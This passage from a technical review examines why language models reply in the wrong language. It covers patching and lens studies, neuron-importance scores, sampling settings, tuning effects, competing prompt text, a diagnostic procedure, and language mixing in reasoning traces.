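Qian and Scherrer found the reverse for related languages. Fifty features at layers 24–25 reproduced 91% to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, but changing them didn't switch the output language. They conclude that a sparse representation and a causal effect at the last position are independent.

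The negative part of this result is weak because copying the whole state switched only 6% to 7% of the outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without a patch. The features therefore had almost no effect to reproduce. Like the patches, the features might well have an effect in the middle of a sentence or when changed at every position.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* shows that the number of positions patched can matter a great deal. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe was 100% accurate at identifying the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, but replacing the state at one position never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the states at the output tokens of all the examples at once transferred it in up to 96% of cases. Output language can't work quite the same way, because single-position patches do transfer English and Italian. But a finer distinction, such as between Swedish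 and Nynorsk, may depend more on the examples.

Other experiments have switched languages with sparse features, as *Multilingual Steering by Design* did in Gemma-2-9B. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) examines where such features get their input in the same model. At layer 29, one attention head contributed more than any other to the features for all four languages tested, which again suggests a head that carries the signal for whichever language is needed. However, the paper measured how closely the head's output matches the features and did not test the effect of removing the head. In other layers or models, the language features seem to come from earlier layers rather than from one dominant head.

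The negative result in Gemma shows only that the features Qian and Scherrer selected don't reproduce the switch to English when changed at one position in the middle of the network. Sparse features may still be able to control the output language.

### A possible path from prompt to output

Together, these studies suggest how information about the target language could move through the model. Early layers mark the language of the prompt's tokens or detect the name of a language. Attention heads in the middle and later layers carry this information to the position where the model predicts the next token. Late feed-forward blocks combine it with the content to produce a word, which then influences the words that follow.

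| Link | Evidence | Tested by changing the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers mark the language | Probes; connections traced in the transcoder study | Not as a separate step |
| Heads bring it to the next token's position | Lasnier and colleagues; Gandikota and colleagues | Yes for what the heads write, not for what they read |
| Later layers use the language at that position | Dumas and colleagues; Qian and Scherrer | Yes, mostly in translation |
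| Late feed-forward blocks turn it into a word | Gandikota and colleagues; the transcoder study | Yes, for single words |
| The first word affects the rest of the reply | Qian and Scherrer; Gurgurov and colleagues | Yes, but the effect varies |

The link between the first two rows is the least certain. The head experiments replaced, added or removed the heads' outputs, which shows that these outputs matter but not which prompt tokens they come from. A language head might get its information from the name "Turkish", the Turkish words in the examples, or a summary that an earlier layer stored at another position. The source could also differ between a translation prompt and an ordinary question in Turkish.

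Gandikota and colleagues tested a comparable link for the location of a shape in an image. They patched the location into the word that names the shape, but kept the image-reading heads' queries, which determine where these heads look, at their original values. The patch then had no effect in 98.4% of cases, so the location must reach the answer through those heads. Researchers could use the same design for language by changing "reply in Turkish" to "reply in Korean" while holding the language heads at their values for Turkish. If the model still replied in Turkish, the choice would depend on these heads. If it switched to Korean, the instruction would have to reach the output by another route.

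## The token at which a reply turns to the wrong language

Researchers can change a model's output language by patching or steering, but in language confusion the language changes without any intervention. Explaining it therefore requires examining the model's internal states just before a real error. Nie, Schmid and Schütze did this with Llama3-8B in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, and concluded that the last layers cause the error. They give good evidence that the error becomes visible in those layers, but don't establish where it begins.

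### Finding the confusion point

The confusion point is the position in a reply of the first token in an unintended language. When a model answers a Turkish question entirely in English, the confusion point is at the first token of the reply. In the Korean text where Command R wrote "would", it is at that word. Nie and colleagues took the idea from research on where bilingual speakers switch languages in a sentence.

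They collected Llama3-8B's replies to the monolingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark and used fastText to find the first token in the wrong language. They don't explain how they got from fastText's labels to a single token. FastText is unreliable on very short texts, so some confusion points may be off by a few tokens, which would affect any measurement taken at the position just before.

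A single token can also be too short for its language to be recognizable. Choo and colleagues use the same definition but identify languages by script, and one character can span several tokens. So they judge a candidate token by letting the model write three more tokens and checking the script of the result.

*Language Confusion Gate* defines a confusion point differently, as any position where the candidates for the next token include one in a different language from the previous token. By this definition, Command R's return to Korean after "would" is also a confusion point. A position can count even if the model then picks a token in the right language.

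Most of Llama3-8B's confusion points are probably near the start of the reply. Nie and colleagues don't report their positions, but the average pass rate of 36.5% and line accuracy of 39.9% allow a rough estimate. If all replies had about the same number of lines, only

$$\frac{39.9 - 36.5}{100 - 36.5} \approx 5\%$$

of the lines in failed replies were in the target language. The share was about 1% for Arabic and Korean and 15% for Spanish. Some failed replies may still have begun with a few words in the right language.

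### Replacing one token

To find out how much depends on the confusion point, Nie and colleagues replaced the token there in the original model's reply with the corresponding token from the multilingual-tuned version of Llama3-8B, which had received the same prompt. These are some of the resulting line-level pass rates, in percent. The last column is the improvement divided by the original difference between the two models.

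| Language | Original model | One token replaced | Tuned model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 34.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 79 |
| Russian | 28.0 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 70 |
| Arabic | 33.0 | 71.0 | 98.3 | 58 |
| German | 19.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 51 |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 37.0 | 97.0 | 33 |
| Korean | 23.0 | 45.0 | 100.0 | 29 |
| Turkish | 33.0 | 50.0 | 95.8 | 27 |
| Average of all 15 | 36.5 | 68.9 | 96.8 | 54 |

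Correcting one token in each failed reply produced a large average gain of 32 points, far more than random variation between runs can explain. On one set of English prompts where no reply needed a correction, that variation lowered the pass rate only from 100% to 98%. Nie's slides for a 2025 talk on *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion* describe the result as approaching the tuned model's performance, but this is an overstatement because the tuned model still scores 28 points higher.

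The ranking of languages is less reliable, because the benchmark uses different prompts for different languages. The Italian prompts are all machine-translated, while the Turkish ones are all written by people. In Portuguese, which has both kinds, the replacement repaired 88% of the failures on machine-translated prompts but only 47% on human-written ones. Turkish still does worse than Chinese and Arabic when all three use prompts from the same human-written set, where the replacement repaired 25% of the Turkish failures, 50% of the Chinese ones and 65% of the Arabic ones.

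### Why one token helps, and why it often isn't enough

The replacement changes only the text from which the model predicts the next token. Once that text includes a Turkish word, later tokens are more likely to be Turkish, and each further Turkish word increases that likelihood.

Attention heads can carry this influence from one word to the next. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared how models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters predict the same continuation after text in the continuation's language and after English text, patching one head at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the same heads mattered for French, German, Italian and Spanish. The language of the preceding text seems to influence the next token through a shared set of heads, much as the target language does in the translation experiments.

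In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, changing the first token's state to English switched most outputs to English. In Llama3-8B, a token in the right language corrected only about half of the failed replies. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a single token is more likely to switch a reply into English than out of it.

The remaining failures could come from switches back to English at later tokens. The benchmark allows 100 tokens per reply, so after the first token is replaced, there are up to 99 more at which the model could switch back. Even if the chance of returning to English for good were only 0.7% at each token, just $0.993^{99} \approx 50\%$ of corrected 100-token replies would stay in the target language.

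However, after the replacement, the average pass rate was 68.9% and line accuracy was 73.3%. By the same estimate as before, only about 14% of the lines in failed replies were in the target language, while nearly half would be expected if replies returned to English at random points. Most of these replies probably went back to English within the first line. One token is apparently too little context to outweigh whatever favored English. Replacing the first two, five or ten tokens would show how much is enough.

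Some replacements may not have introduced the target language, because the tuned model's reply might begin with a number, a quotation mark or a name. Llama-3 also splits Devanagari characters into bytes, so the new token in a Hindi reply could be just a fragment of a letter. If a reply switched partway and the new token came from the same position in the tuned model's own reply, that token may not have fit the text before it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't give an upper limit on what a better replacement could achieve.

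A useful control would insert an arbitrary common word in the target language. If this worked equally well, the effect would depend on the token's language rather than on the tuned model's choice of how to begin. Neither version could show which layers produced the wrong token, because both change the text and not the internal states.

### Lens readings just before the confusion point

Nie and colleagues applied the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction, to replies in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. They read the state that produces the first wrong-language token in confused replies, just before the confusion point, and a state that produces an output token in correct ones. At each layer, they took the ten most probable tokens, identified each token's language with fastText, and recorded how many were in English and how many in the target language, along with each group's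 total probability.

| Layers | Correct replies | Confused replies |
|---|---|---|
| Early and middle | English leads | English leads |
| Last few | Target language rises steeply and overtakes English | English stays ahead or gains |

As in Llama-2, English leads in the middle layers even when the reply is in the correct language. Replies in the correct and wrong languages differ in whether the target language overtakes English in the final layers.

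Nie and colleagues sorted the replies by output language, so the two groups were bound to differ at the end. How late they separate is more informative, but several features of the comparison make that point hard to locate.

The groups are small and come from different prompts. Judging by the pass rates, there were only about 17 confused replies in Portuguese, and about 33 correct ones in Turkish and 31 in Chinese. The questions that Llama3-8B answered in English may also have covered different subjects from those it answered in Turkish. Position in the reply could also matter. If the readings for correct replies come from the middle and most of those for confused replies come from the beginning, the model had earlier target-language words to draw on only in the correct replies.

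The lens may also miss earlier differences. Nie and colleagues used the public tuned-lens implementation and don't report which languages its training text covered. If that text was mainly English, the lens would have had little training on how the middle layers represent an upcoming Turkish word, unlike the multilingual lens that Bayazit and colleagues trained.

### Which neurons produce the wrong token

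Nie and colleagues next looked for the feed-forward neurons that contribute most to the token at the confusion point. Let $x = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)}$ be the state in layer $\ell$ after attention has added its part. The importance of neuron $i$ for the wrong token $w$ is the gain in log probability when the neuron adds its output $g_i v_i$ (its activation times its fixed vector),

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \log p(w \mid x + g_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid x),$$

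where $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability of $w$ when one applies the output matrix directly to $x$.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only *water* and *su*, the wrong token is *water*, and $x$ gives them scores of 3 and 1. *Water* then has a probability of about 88%. If a neuron changes the scores to 3.5 and 0.5, it raises the probability to about 95%, and its importance is $\log(0.953/0.881) \approx 0.08$. A neuron that changes neither score has an importance of zero.

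Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. For each confused reply, Nie and colleagues selected the 300 highest-scoring neurons, less than 0.07% of the total. These were heavily concentrated in the final layers, both for a single Chinese prompt asking for the meaning of a saying and for the Chinese prompts as a whole. Some of the same neurons appeared repeatedly across replies.

They then scored the neurons of the tuned model on the same prompts. Most neurons that were important for confusion in the original model were much less so in the tuned one, although a few stayed important or became more so. Nie and colleagues conclude that multilingual tuning suppresses neurons that cause confusion. But the score depends on each neuron's activation as well as its vector, so it can fall even if tuning left the neuron's own weights unchanged. If earlier layers of the tuned model send a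 stronger signal for Chinese, for example, late neurons that promote English words will be less active.

### Does a late failure have a late cause?

Nie states the conclusion most strongly in the slides, calling language confusion "not a gradual drift, but a late-stage failure" to turn concepts into words of the target language. The published paper's abstract also attributes confusion to failed transitions in the final layers. The lens readings and neuron scores fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the last layers worked properly and had received too weak a signal for the target language.

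The invented ten-layer model from the first section can illustrate this. In a normal run on the Turkish question, the language mark is 2.2 from layer 4 on, and layer 8 responds by putting *su* ahead of *water*. Suppose one version of the model has a faulty neuron in layer 5 that subtracts 2.5 from the mark, while in another version the mark is intact but layer 8 doesn't respond to it.

| | Fault in layer 5 | Fault in layer 8 |
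|---|---|---|
| Language mark after layer 5 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| Word that leads in layers 5–7 | *water* | *water* |
| Word that leads in layers 8–10 | *water* | *water* |
| Reply if a normal state replaces the one after layer 6 | *su* | *water* |
| Reply if a normal state replaces the one after layer 8 | *su* | *su* |

In both versions, the logit lens shows English leading in the middle layers, as in a normal run, but the transition at layer 8 never happens. In the first version, however, layer 8 is working correctly, and the last layers fail to produce Turkish only because a neuron in layer 5 has removed the signal.

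The importance score would miss that neuron. The language mark has no direct effect through the output matrix, so the neuron's importance for *water* is zero, even though the model would reply *su* without it. A neuron in layer 9 that lowers the word form by 0.5 would score 0.08, as in the earlier example, even though the model would still reply *water* without it. The score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effects through later layers. It therefore tends to rank neurons near the end higher, because they have few later layers to act through. Setting 100 high-scoring neurons to zero did reduce language confusion, but this doesn't show that the confusion began in them, since blocking the last step of a process can stop it even if it began earlier.

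Correct and confused replies come from the same weights, so the last layers can only treat them differently if they receive different information. The difference must therefore begin earlier, either in the signal for the target language or in the content. A weaker version of the late-layer explanation could still be right, in which the last layers fail to produce the Turkish words for some content even when the signal for Turkish is clear.

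Experiments on other tasks have produced late errors by changing earlier parts of the network. Gandikota and colleagues made Qwen3-VL-8B give almost all its answers in English by changing only its language heads, leaving the weights of the late feed-forward blocks intact. A wrong signal is therefore enough to make the model answer in the wrong language. But these heads are in the second half of the network, so the result doesn't show that the signal has to go wrong early.

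*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) found a wider gap for a different kind of error, failures caused by changing the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, signs of the failure became clear only in late layers, but patching in states from the unchanged prompt helped most at layer 1 and still helped through layer 8. In Qwen2.5-14B, patches in the first and middle thirds of the layers repaired 73.1% and 71.1% of the failures, compared with 42.3% in the last third and 20.5% for random patches. Early patches have an advantage here because the errors came from changes to the input. Still, the layer where a failure showed was a poor guide to where a repair would work.

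### A patching experiment that would decide

Patching could separate the two explanations, as in the last two rows of the invented example. The two versions of Llama3-8B are well suited to this because they have the same architecture and different error rates. For each confused reply, both models would read the same prompt and the same reply up to the confusion point. The experiment would then have three steps:

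1. Save the tuned model's state at the position just before the confusion point, after layer $\ell$.
2. Copy it into the original model at the same position and layer, and let the original model's remaining layers run.
3. Record the total probability of target-language tokens, then repeat this for every layer.

If $p_{\text{orig}}$ and $p_{\text{tuned}}$ are the two models' own probabilities and $p_\ell$ is the probability after the patch, the share of the difference that the patch recovers is

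$$R_\ell = \frac{p_\ell - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{tuned}} - p_{\text{orig}}}.$$

If Turkish has a probability of 10% in the original model, 90% in the tuned model and 70% after a patch, the patch recovers 75% of the difference. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) also measures recovery as a percentage, in a model that switches from English to French after a trigger sequence.

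A patch after the last layer always recovers everything because it copies the tuned model's final state, so the result that matters is the earliest layer at which patching works. If a patch at layer 16 restored Turkish, the original model's later layers could evidently write it when given the right state, and the error would have begun earlier. If patches worked only in the last few layers, this would support Nie and colleagues' explanation.

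A failed patch in the middle layers would be harder to interpret, because attention in later layers could bring back a signal for English from the rest of the prompt. The tuned model's states may also not work in the original model. Researchers could check this on prompts that both models answer correctly. To separate language from content, they could add donor states from other questions in the same language, as Qian and Scherrer did. They could also avoid using a second model by taking donor states from the original model, run with "answer in Turkish" added to the prompt.

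Nie and colleagues did not run such an experiment. Qian and Scherrer come closest, but their failing runs are poor translations, usually in the right language, so their patches typically move the output away from the target language. One of their pairs resembled language confusion. When they asked Gemma-3-4B to translate English into Kashmiri, fastText identified 91.8% of the outputs as Hindi. But the donor's output was also Hindi, so patching couldn't have restored Kashmiri, and they left the pair out of their comparison of onset layers.

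*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why negative instructions backfire, shows how the missing test of the cause could be done. Like Nie and colleagues, the study found that failures and successes separate in late layers, but it then tested the cause by patching 250 prompts, replacing either the whole state or only attention's contribution at each layer. In language confusion, replacing only attention's contribution would show whether attention in the original model brings too little information about the target language to the position before the confusion point.

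### Replies that switch partway

A reply that is in English from its first token may fail for a different reason than one that switches partway. Before the first token, the model has only the prompt, so a weak or misleading language signal there is a plausible cause of errors that begin at the first token, as in the mixed-language prompts of Oh and colleagues.

When a model switches languages partway through a reply, the text it has already written is in the target language, so attention can draw on much more evidence of which language to use. This makes a weak language signal a less likely explanation and a problem in the late layers a more likely one. The model may have settled on a meaning for which an English word is much easier to produce than a Korean one.

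A reply can also switch to the wrong language by chance, without a failed transition in any layer, because random sampling can pick a less probable token. *Language Confusion Gate* found that at confusion points in Qwen3-8B, the token in the wrong language was the most probable one only 56.74% of the time. In the other cases, always choosing the most probable token would have avoided that wrong token.

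Switches partway through a reply also allow a better comparison than different prompts do, because researchers could compare the state just before the switch with states a few tokens earlier, when the model was still writing in the right language. Nie and colleagues' lens curves average over both these switches and errors at the start of a reply. If most of Llama3-8B's confusion points are at the start, the averages would look nearly the same even if partway switches had a completely different cause.

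## Telling apart the other causes of wrong-language output

An unlucky draw at one token, training that favors English, foreign text in the prompt or a gap in the model's vocabulary can also make a model reply in the wrong language, even if its last layers work correctly. These causes can combine, because the program can draw an English word only if the model gives it some probability, and that probability depends on the training and the prompt.

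### Sampling

Most chat programs draw the next token at random, and two settings control the draw. The temperature $T$ divides the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the token probabilities more equal, and a low one favors the most probable token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling draws only from the nucleus, the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value $p$.

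Marchisio and colleagues use their invented "quick brown" example to show how sharply these settings can change the risk. At $T = 1$, the three most likely English words have a combined probability of 73.1%. This is just below a $p$ of 0.75, so the Chinese word for fox enters the nucleus and has a 16% chance of being drawn. Lowering $p$ to 0.7 or $T$ to 0.5 excludes it.

They then examined Command R's replies to 15 Chinese prompts at a temperature of 0.7. Five replies contained English, with nine switches in total. At the switches, the nucleus held an average of 3.56 tokens, compared with 1.61 elsewhere, and the entropy averaged 1.23, compared with 0.36 elsewhere. In one reply, the English word "called" was the third most likely candidate but still had a 22% chance.

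Nine switches are a small sample. The prompts may also be unusual, since a third of these replies contained English, while about 89% of Command R's Chinese replies on the full benchmark passed both tests at the same temperature. A flat distribution also doesn't rule out a deeper cause, because the probabilities may be flat where the model has no well-learned Chinese word.

Even a tiny risk per token adds up over a long reply. If each of $n$ tokens has a chance $q$ of being in the wrong language, the chance of at least one such token is

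$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.1\%$, a 500-token reply has a $1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$ chance of containing at least one stray word. For 100 tokens, the limit in the Language Confusion Benchmark, the chance is about 10%, so the benchmark may understate how often long replies contain one.

The risk is concentrated in certain positions and replies, but the formula assumes that it is the same for every token, whatever came before. If one reply in ten has a risk of 1% per token and the others have none, the average is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of 500-token replies will contain an error. The formula also leaves out what happens after the first wrong token, when the model may return to the target language immediately or continue in the new one.

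Marchisio and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on Command R. These are pass rates in percent:

| Temperature | Monolingual, word level | Monolingual, line level | Cross-lingual, line level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 68.1 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| 1.0 | 86.5 | 96.8 | 64.0 |

A high temperature mostly adds stray words, especially in Japanese and Chinese, where the word-level rate fell to about 75% at $T = 1$. It can't explain most of the cross-lingual failures, because 32% of cross-lingual replies failed even with greedy decoding, which doesn't sample at random. Reducing $p$ from 0.75 to 0.1 raised the word-level rate by only about a point, but these tests used a temperature of 0.3, so the nucleus was probably already small.

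Beam search instead develops several partial replies in parallel and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Keeping 10 partial replies rather than 1 raised the monolingual word-level rate from 97.8% to 99.0% but lowered the cross-lingual line-level rate from 74.1% to 68.4%. For some prompts, an English reply may be more probable as a whole than one in the requested language, so a wider search finds it more often.

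Marchisio and colleagues suggest that beam search may reduce language confusion, partly because its best cross-lingual result, 74.1%, is higher than nucleus sampling's 68.2%. But the 74.1% comes from a beam size of one, which is greedy decoding, and greedy decoding scored 68.1% in the temperature experiment. The two experiments must differ in some other way, so their results aren't comparable.

An unusual decoding rule can change the language of whole replies. *IHDec* (2026) describes a method that adjusts token scores by contrasting sets of predictions, so that a model follows higher-priority instructions. Leaving out a normalization step raised the share of non-English replies in one test from 3.7% to 26.5%. Many of the non-English replies were in Chinese, although few prompts asked for a language other than English.

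Compressing the model's weights seems to matter less. Over five runs, Command R+ with its weights stored in 4 bits did as well as the original on monolingual prompts and about one point worse on cross-lingual ones. A single run showed a larger drop in its Indonesian pass rate, from 97% to 91%.

### Training

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, and preference tuning trains it to favor the better of two answers. Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on the monolingual prompts. These are line-level pass rates in percent:

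| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98 | 48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95 | 46 |
| Command R | 86 | 99 |
| Command R+ | 82 | 99 |

Tuning can cause language confusion or nearly eliminate it. The base version of Llama 3 continued almost all Korean prompts in Korean, but the tuned version answered none of them entirely in Korean. The comparison is not quite fair, because a base model can pass by continuing the user's text without answering. It can also fail for an unrelated reason, as Command R's base model did when it translated a request instead of answering it.

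To isolate the effect of the training language, Marchisio and colleagues tuned Command R's base model in several ways.

| Training | Monolingual, line level | Monolingual, word level | Cross-lingual, line level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
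| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

English-only tuning made the model answer in the wrong language more often. Multilingual instruction tuning almost eliminated the problem at the line level, although 90% of its data was in English. A small share of data in other languages is apparently enough to teach the model to answer in the user's language.

Marchisio and colleagues attribute the failures of the tuned Llama models to English-centric tuning. Their experiment supports an effect in this direction, but a much smaller one. English tuning lowered the average pass rate of Command R's base model by 8 points, or 12 with preference tuning, while Llama 3's fell by 49. The effect also varied by language. After English instruction tuning, the Arabic pass rate fell from 95% to 54%, but the Italian rate rose from 74% to 96% and the Chinese rate from 68% to 82%.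 The tuning may have helped in Italian and Chinese by teaching the model to answer requests instead of translating them.

On cross-lingual prompts, English instruction tuning worked as well as multilingual tuning. Marchisio and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts are in English, so the model mainly needs to learn to follow English instructions such as "Reply in French".

Preference tuning lowered the monolingual word-level rate in both cases, even when half of its data was multilingual. It therefore seems to add stray words at least partly for reasons other than the language of its data.

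Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones, may also cause wrong-language output. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) presents a proof that this training alone sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift, whereas supervised tuning keeps the drift within a fixed bound. But "drift" in this paper includes strange wording within English, and the proof doesn't show how often a model will switch to another language.

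The most direct way to test whether training causes wrong-language output is to give the same prompt to two versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* uses such a pair, Llama3-8B and its multilingual-tuned version.

### Competing languages in the prompt

A prompt may contain evidence for more than one output language. For instance, English instructions made Qwen-3-32B answer far less often in the language of the question. A model can also miss an explicit request for a language. Command R passed on about 87% of prompts that began with a separate instruction such as "Reply in French" and 85% of those that ended with one, but only 69% of those that included the request in the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". For Command R+, the gap was 4 to 5 points. Marchisio and colleagues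 found no clear effect of prompt length.

Worked examples in another language can also make a model answer in the wrong language. When Marchisio and colleagues added one such example, Command R's monolingual line-level pass rate fell from 98.6% to 68.3%. Even for English prompts, it fell from 99.5% to 5.5%. Yet similar examples helped Command R's base model, whose pass rate rose from 85% with no examples to 94% with one and 99% with five. The base model presumably needed the examples to learn that it should answer the question, which the tuned model had already been trained to do.

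Philippy and colleagues found that the effect of the examples' language varied considerably between models, but less within a model family. Examples that work well with one model may therefore cause confusion in another.

Some systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that most wrong-language replies in such a system were in English, whether or not the retrieved text was. The model evidently doesn't just copy the documents' language. Foreign text may instead weaken the evidence for the user's language, so that the model falls back on the bias towards English it learned in training. A Chinese document could then lead to an English answer to a Turkish question, and removing only the English text from the prompt would not reveal the cause.

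Sometimes the prompt contains contradictory instructions. In an example from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) demanded English only, while the user demanded French only. The reply began with a long passage in French and then drifted into English. When the system prompt demanded French and the user demanded English, the model wrote a long blog post in French. These are single replies, but the first shows how conflicting instructions can make a model switch languages partway through a reply.

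One can test for competition by translating the instructions, examples and documents into the target language one at a time. If translating only the examples corrects the reply's language, they were at least part of the cause.

### Missing words in the target language

A model may represent a concept but lack a well-learned word for it in the target language. It can then output a more familiar word from another language, not necessarily English. When Qian and Scherrer asked Gemma-3-4B for Kashmiri, it mostly wrote Hindi.

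*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* offers some evidence on how such gaps arise. It compared small models trained on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. One task was to complete the sentence "The opposite of 'men' is" in each language. When the prompt was in Arabic, a group of features related to men and women was missing in the model trained on 90% English but present in the model trained on 50% English. Adding the missing features to the 90% model made it produce the correct Arabic word, so its later layers could still produce the word but hadn't received a strong enough signal for it.

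Tokenization made Arabic harder too, even though the tokenizer had learned from equal amounts of text in all five languages. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English words. In Arabic, 89% of the fragments had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English. The Arabic for "the radar", *al-radar*, became "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first few layers had to reassemble the word before they could process its meaning. Languages whose words were more fragmented tended to have weaker connections from the input tokens to the features needed for the answer.

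This is only indirect evidence about language confusion. When the models failed the opposites task, they seem to have repeated the word for "men" instead of switching languages. The missing features relate to the concept as much as to the Arabic word for it. The models were also very small, and larger ones may have fewer such gaps.

A model can also output a wrong-language word when the target language has several good options that split the probability. Suppose three Turkish tokens could begin the next word, with a probability of 20% each, and one English token has 40%. Turkish has 60% in total, but greedy decoding picks the English token because it is the most likely single token. The output looks the same as it would if the model had no suitable Turkish word.

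### Diagnosing one failing reply

Because these causes look alike in the output, a single failing reply needs several tests. Before changing anything, it helps to generate the reply about 20 times with the original settings. If it fails 39% of the time, a single repeat will succeed 61% of the time by luck alone. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Repeat the prompt with greedy decoding.
2. Name the target language in a separate instruction at the end of the prompt.
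3. Run the model on the original prompt and the reply up to the confusion point, and add up the probabilities of all tokens in the target language. Do this with and without the instruction from step 2.
4. Ask the same question in English and compare the quality of the answer.

The table lists the clearest combinations of outcomes.

| Greedy reply | Reply with the language named | Target-language probability at the confusion point | Answer in English | Most likely cause |
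|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | Right language | High | Good | Sampling |
| Wrong language | Right language | Low, but rises when the language is named | Good | Competing text in the prompt, or training that favors English |
| Wrong language | Wrong language | Low even when the language is named | Good | Missing words, or training that overrides the instruction |
| Wrong language | Wrong language | Low even when the language is named | Poor | The model may lack the content itself, so the test can't isolate a language problem |

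A correct greedy reply is weak evidence on its own, because it may use different wording and never reach the point where the original went wrong. Step 3 avoids this by keeping the earlier text fixed. It requires access to the model's probabilities, ideally before the temperature and nucleus settings change them. Adding up the probabilities of all target-language tokens is better than looking only at the most probable one, as the Turkish example shows. Numbers and punctuation belong to no language, and many Latin-script fragments could belong to several, so the total is more reliable for a language such as Korean than for Spanish.

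Naming the target language in the prompt can help show whether a model that answers in the wrong language is able to write the right one. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct for summaries in eight languages, first with an ordinary prompt in the target language and then with one that also named it. The share of replies in the wrong language fell from 98.5% to 0.4% in Hindi, from 98.9% to 9.1% in Chinese and from 99.6% to 27.3% in Korean. The model could evidently write Hindi but rarely did so unless the prompt named it. The Japanese result is doubtful. Reportedly, 98% of the summaries from the first prompt were in the wrong language, yet they overlapped with the Japanese reference summaries as much as those from the second prompt did, so one of the two measurements must be wrong.

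If naming the language makes the model answer in it, the original failure could have come from the prompt or the training. It probably came from training if it persists when the whole prompt is in the target language but disappears in a differently tuned version of the model.

A model that ignores an instruction to use a language may still be able to write it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested five models tuned to reason in the language of the question. When given a Greek question and told to reason in English, two of them never did, probably not because they couldn't write English. The paper concludes that a model tuned towards a single output language can learn to ignore language instructions. Asking the model to translate just the word or phrase where the reply switched languages tests whether missing vocabulary caused the switch. If the model translates it easily, the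 word isn't missing, though the model may still have trouble producing it in a longer reply.

None of the four steps can locate the error within the network, which would require a patching experiment.

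## Language switching inside the written reasoning of models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. It may work through a Chinese question partly in English and then answer in Chinese. The switch is an error if the user asked for reasoning in Chinese, or if someone who reads only Chinese has to check the steps. It isn't necessarily an error if only the answer matters and nobody specified a language for the trace.

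Training helps explain why reasoning traces and answers differ in language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by rewarding correct final answers and the required format. The rewards did not depend on the language of the reasoning, and the traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

The trace can be in the wrong language even when the prompt specifies one. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* instructed models to reason and answer in the language of a mathematics problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic at any of the four difficulty levels. Yet for each of the eight languages, including Arabic, at least 90% of its answers were in the requested language, even on the hardest problems.

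### Languages, subjects and difficulty

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied R1, its distilled versions (smaller models trained on its outputs), several Qwen models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They used exam questions from 18 subjects in 15 languages, and logic puzzles in six. In the puzzles, some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth, and the model has to work out which are which. The puzzles get harder as the number of characters increases from two to eight.

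They identified the language of each line with fastText and measured mixing by the entropy of the languages' average shares, which is zero if every line is in the same language. Because the shares are averaged over many traces, high entropy doesn't prove that any single trace switches languages. If half the traces were entirely in Hindi and half entirely in English, the entropy would be the same as if every trace were half Hindi and half English. A model that always reasoned about Hindi questions in English would score zero.

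The reasoning mostly stayed in the prompt's language when the prompt was in English or Chinese. It often included English or Chinese when the prompt was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, though the final answers mostly stayed in the prompt's language. Mixing also tended to increase with difficulty. In the distilled version of R1 based on Llama 3.3 70B, the entropy was 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high school and 0.39 for college. Formulas may explain some of this increase, since fastText can misidentify them and harder mathematics probably contains more of them, but the puzzles contain few formulas and mostly show the same trend.

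Distillation increased mixing. The same 70B model had an average entropy of 0.23 on the puzzles, compared with 0.07 for the Llama model it was based on. For Arabic, entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.51. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples were mostly in English and Chinese.

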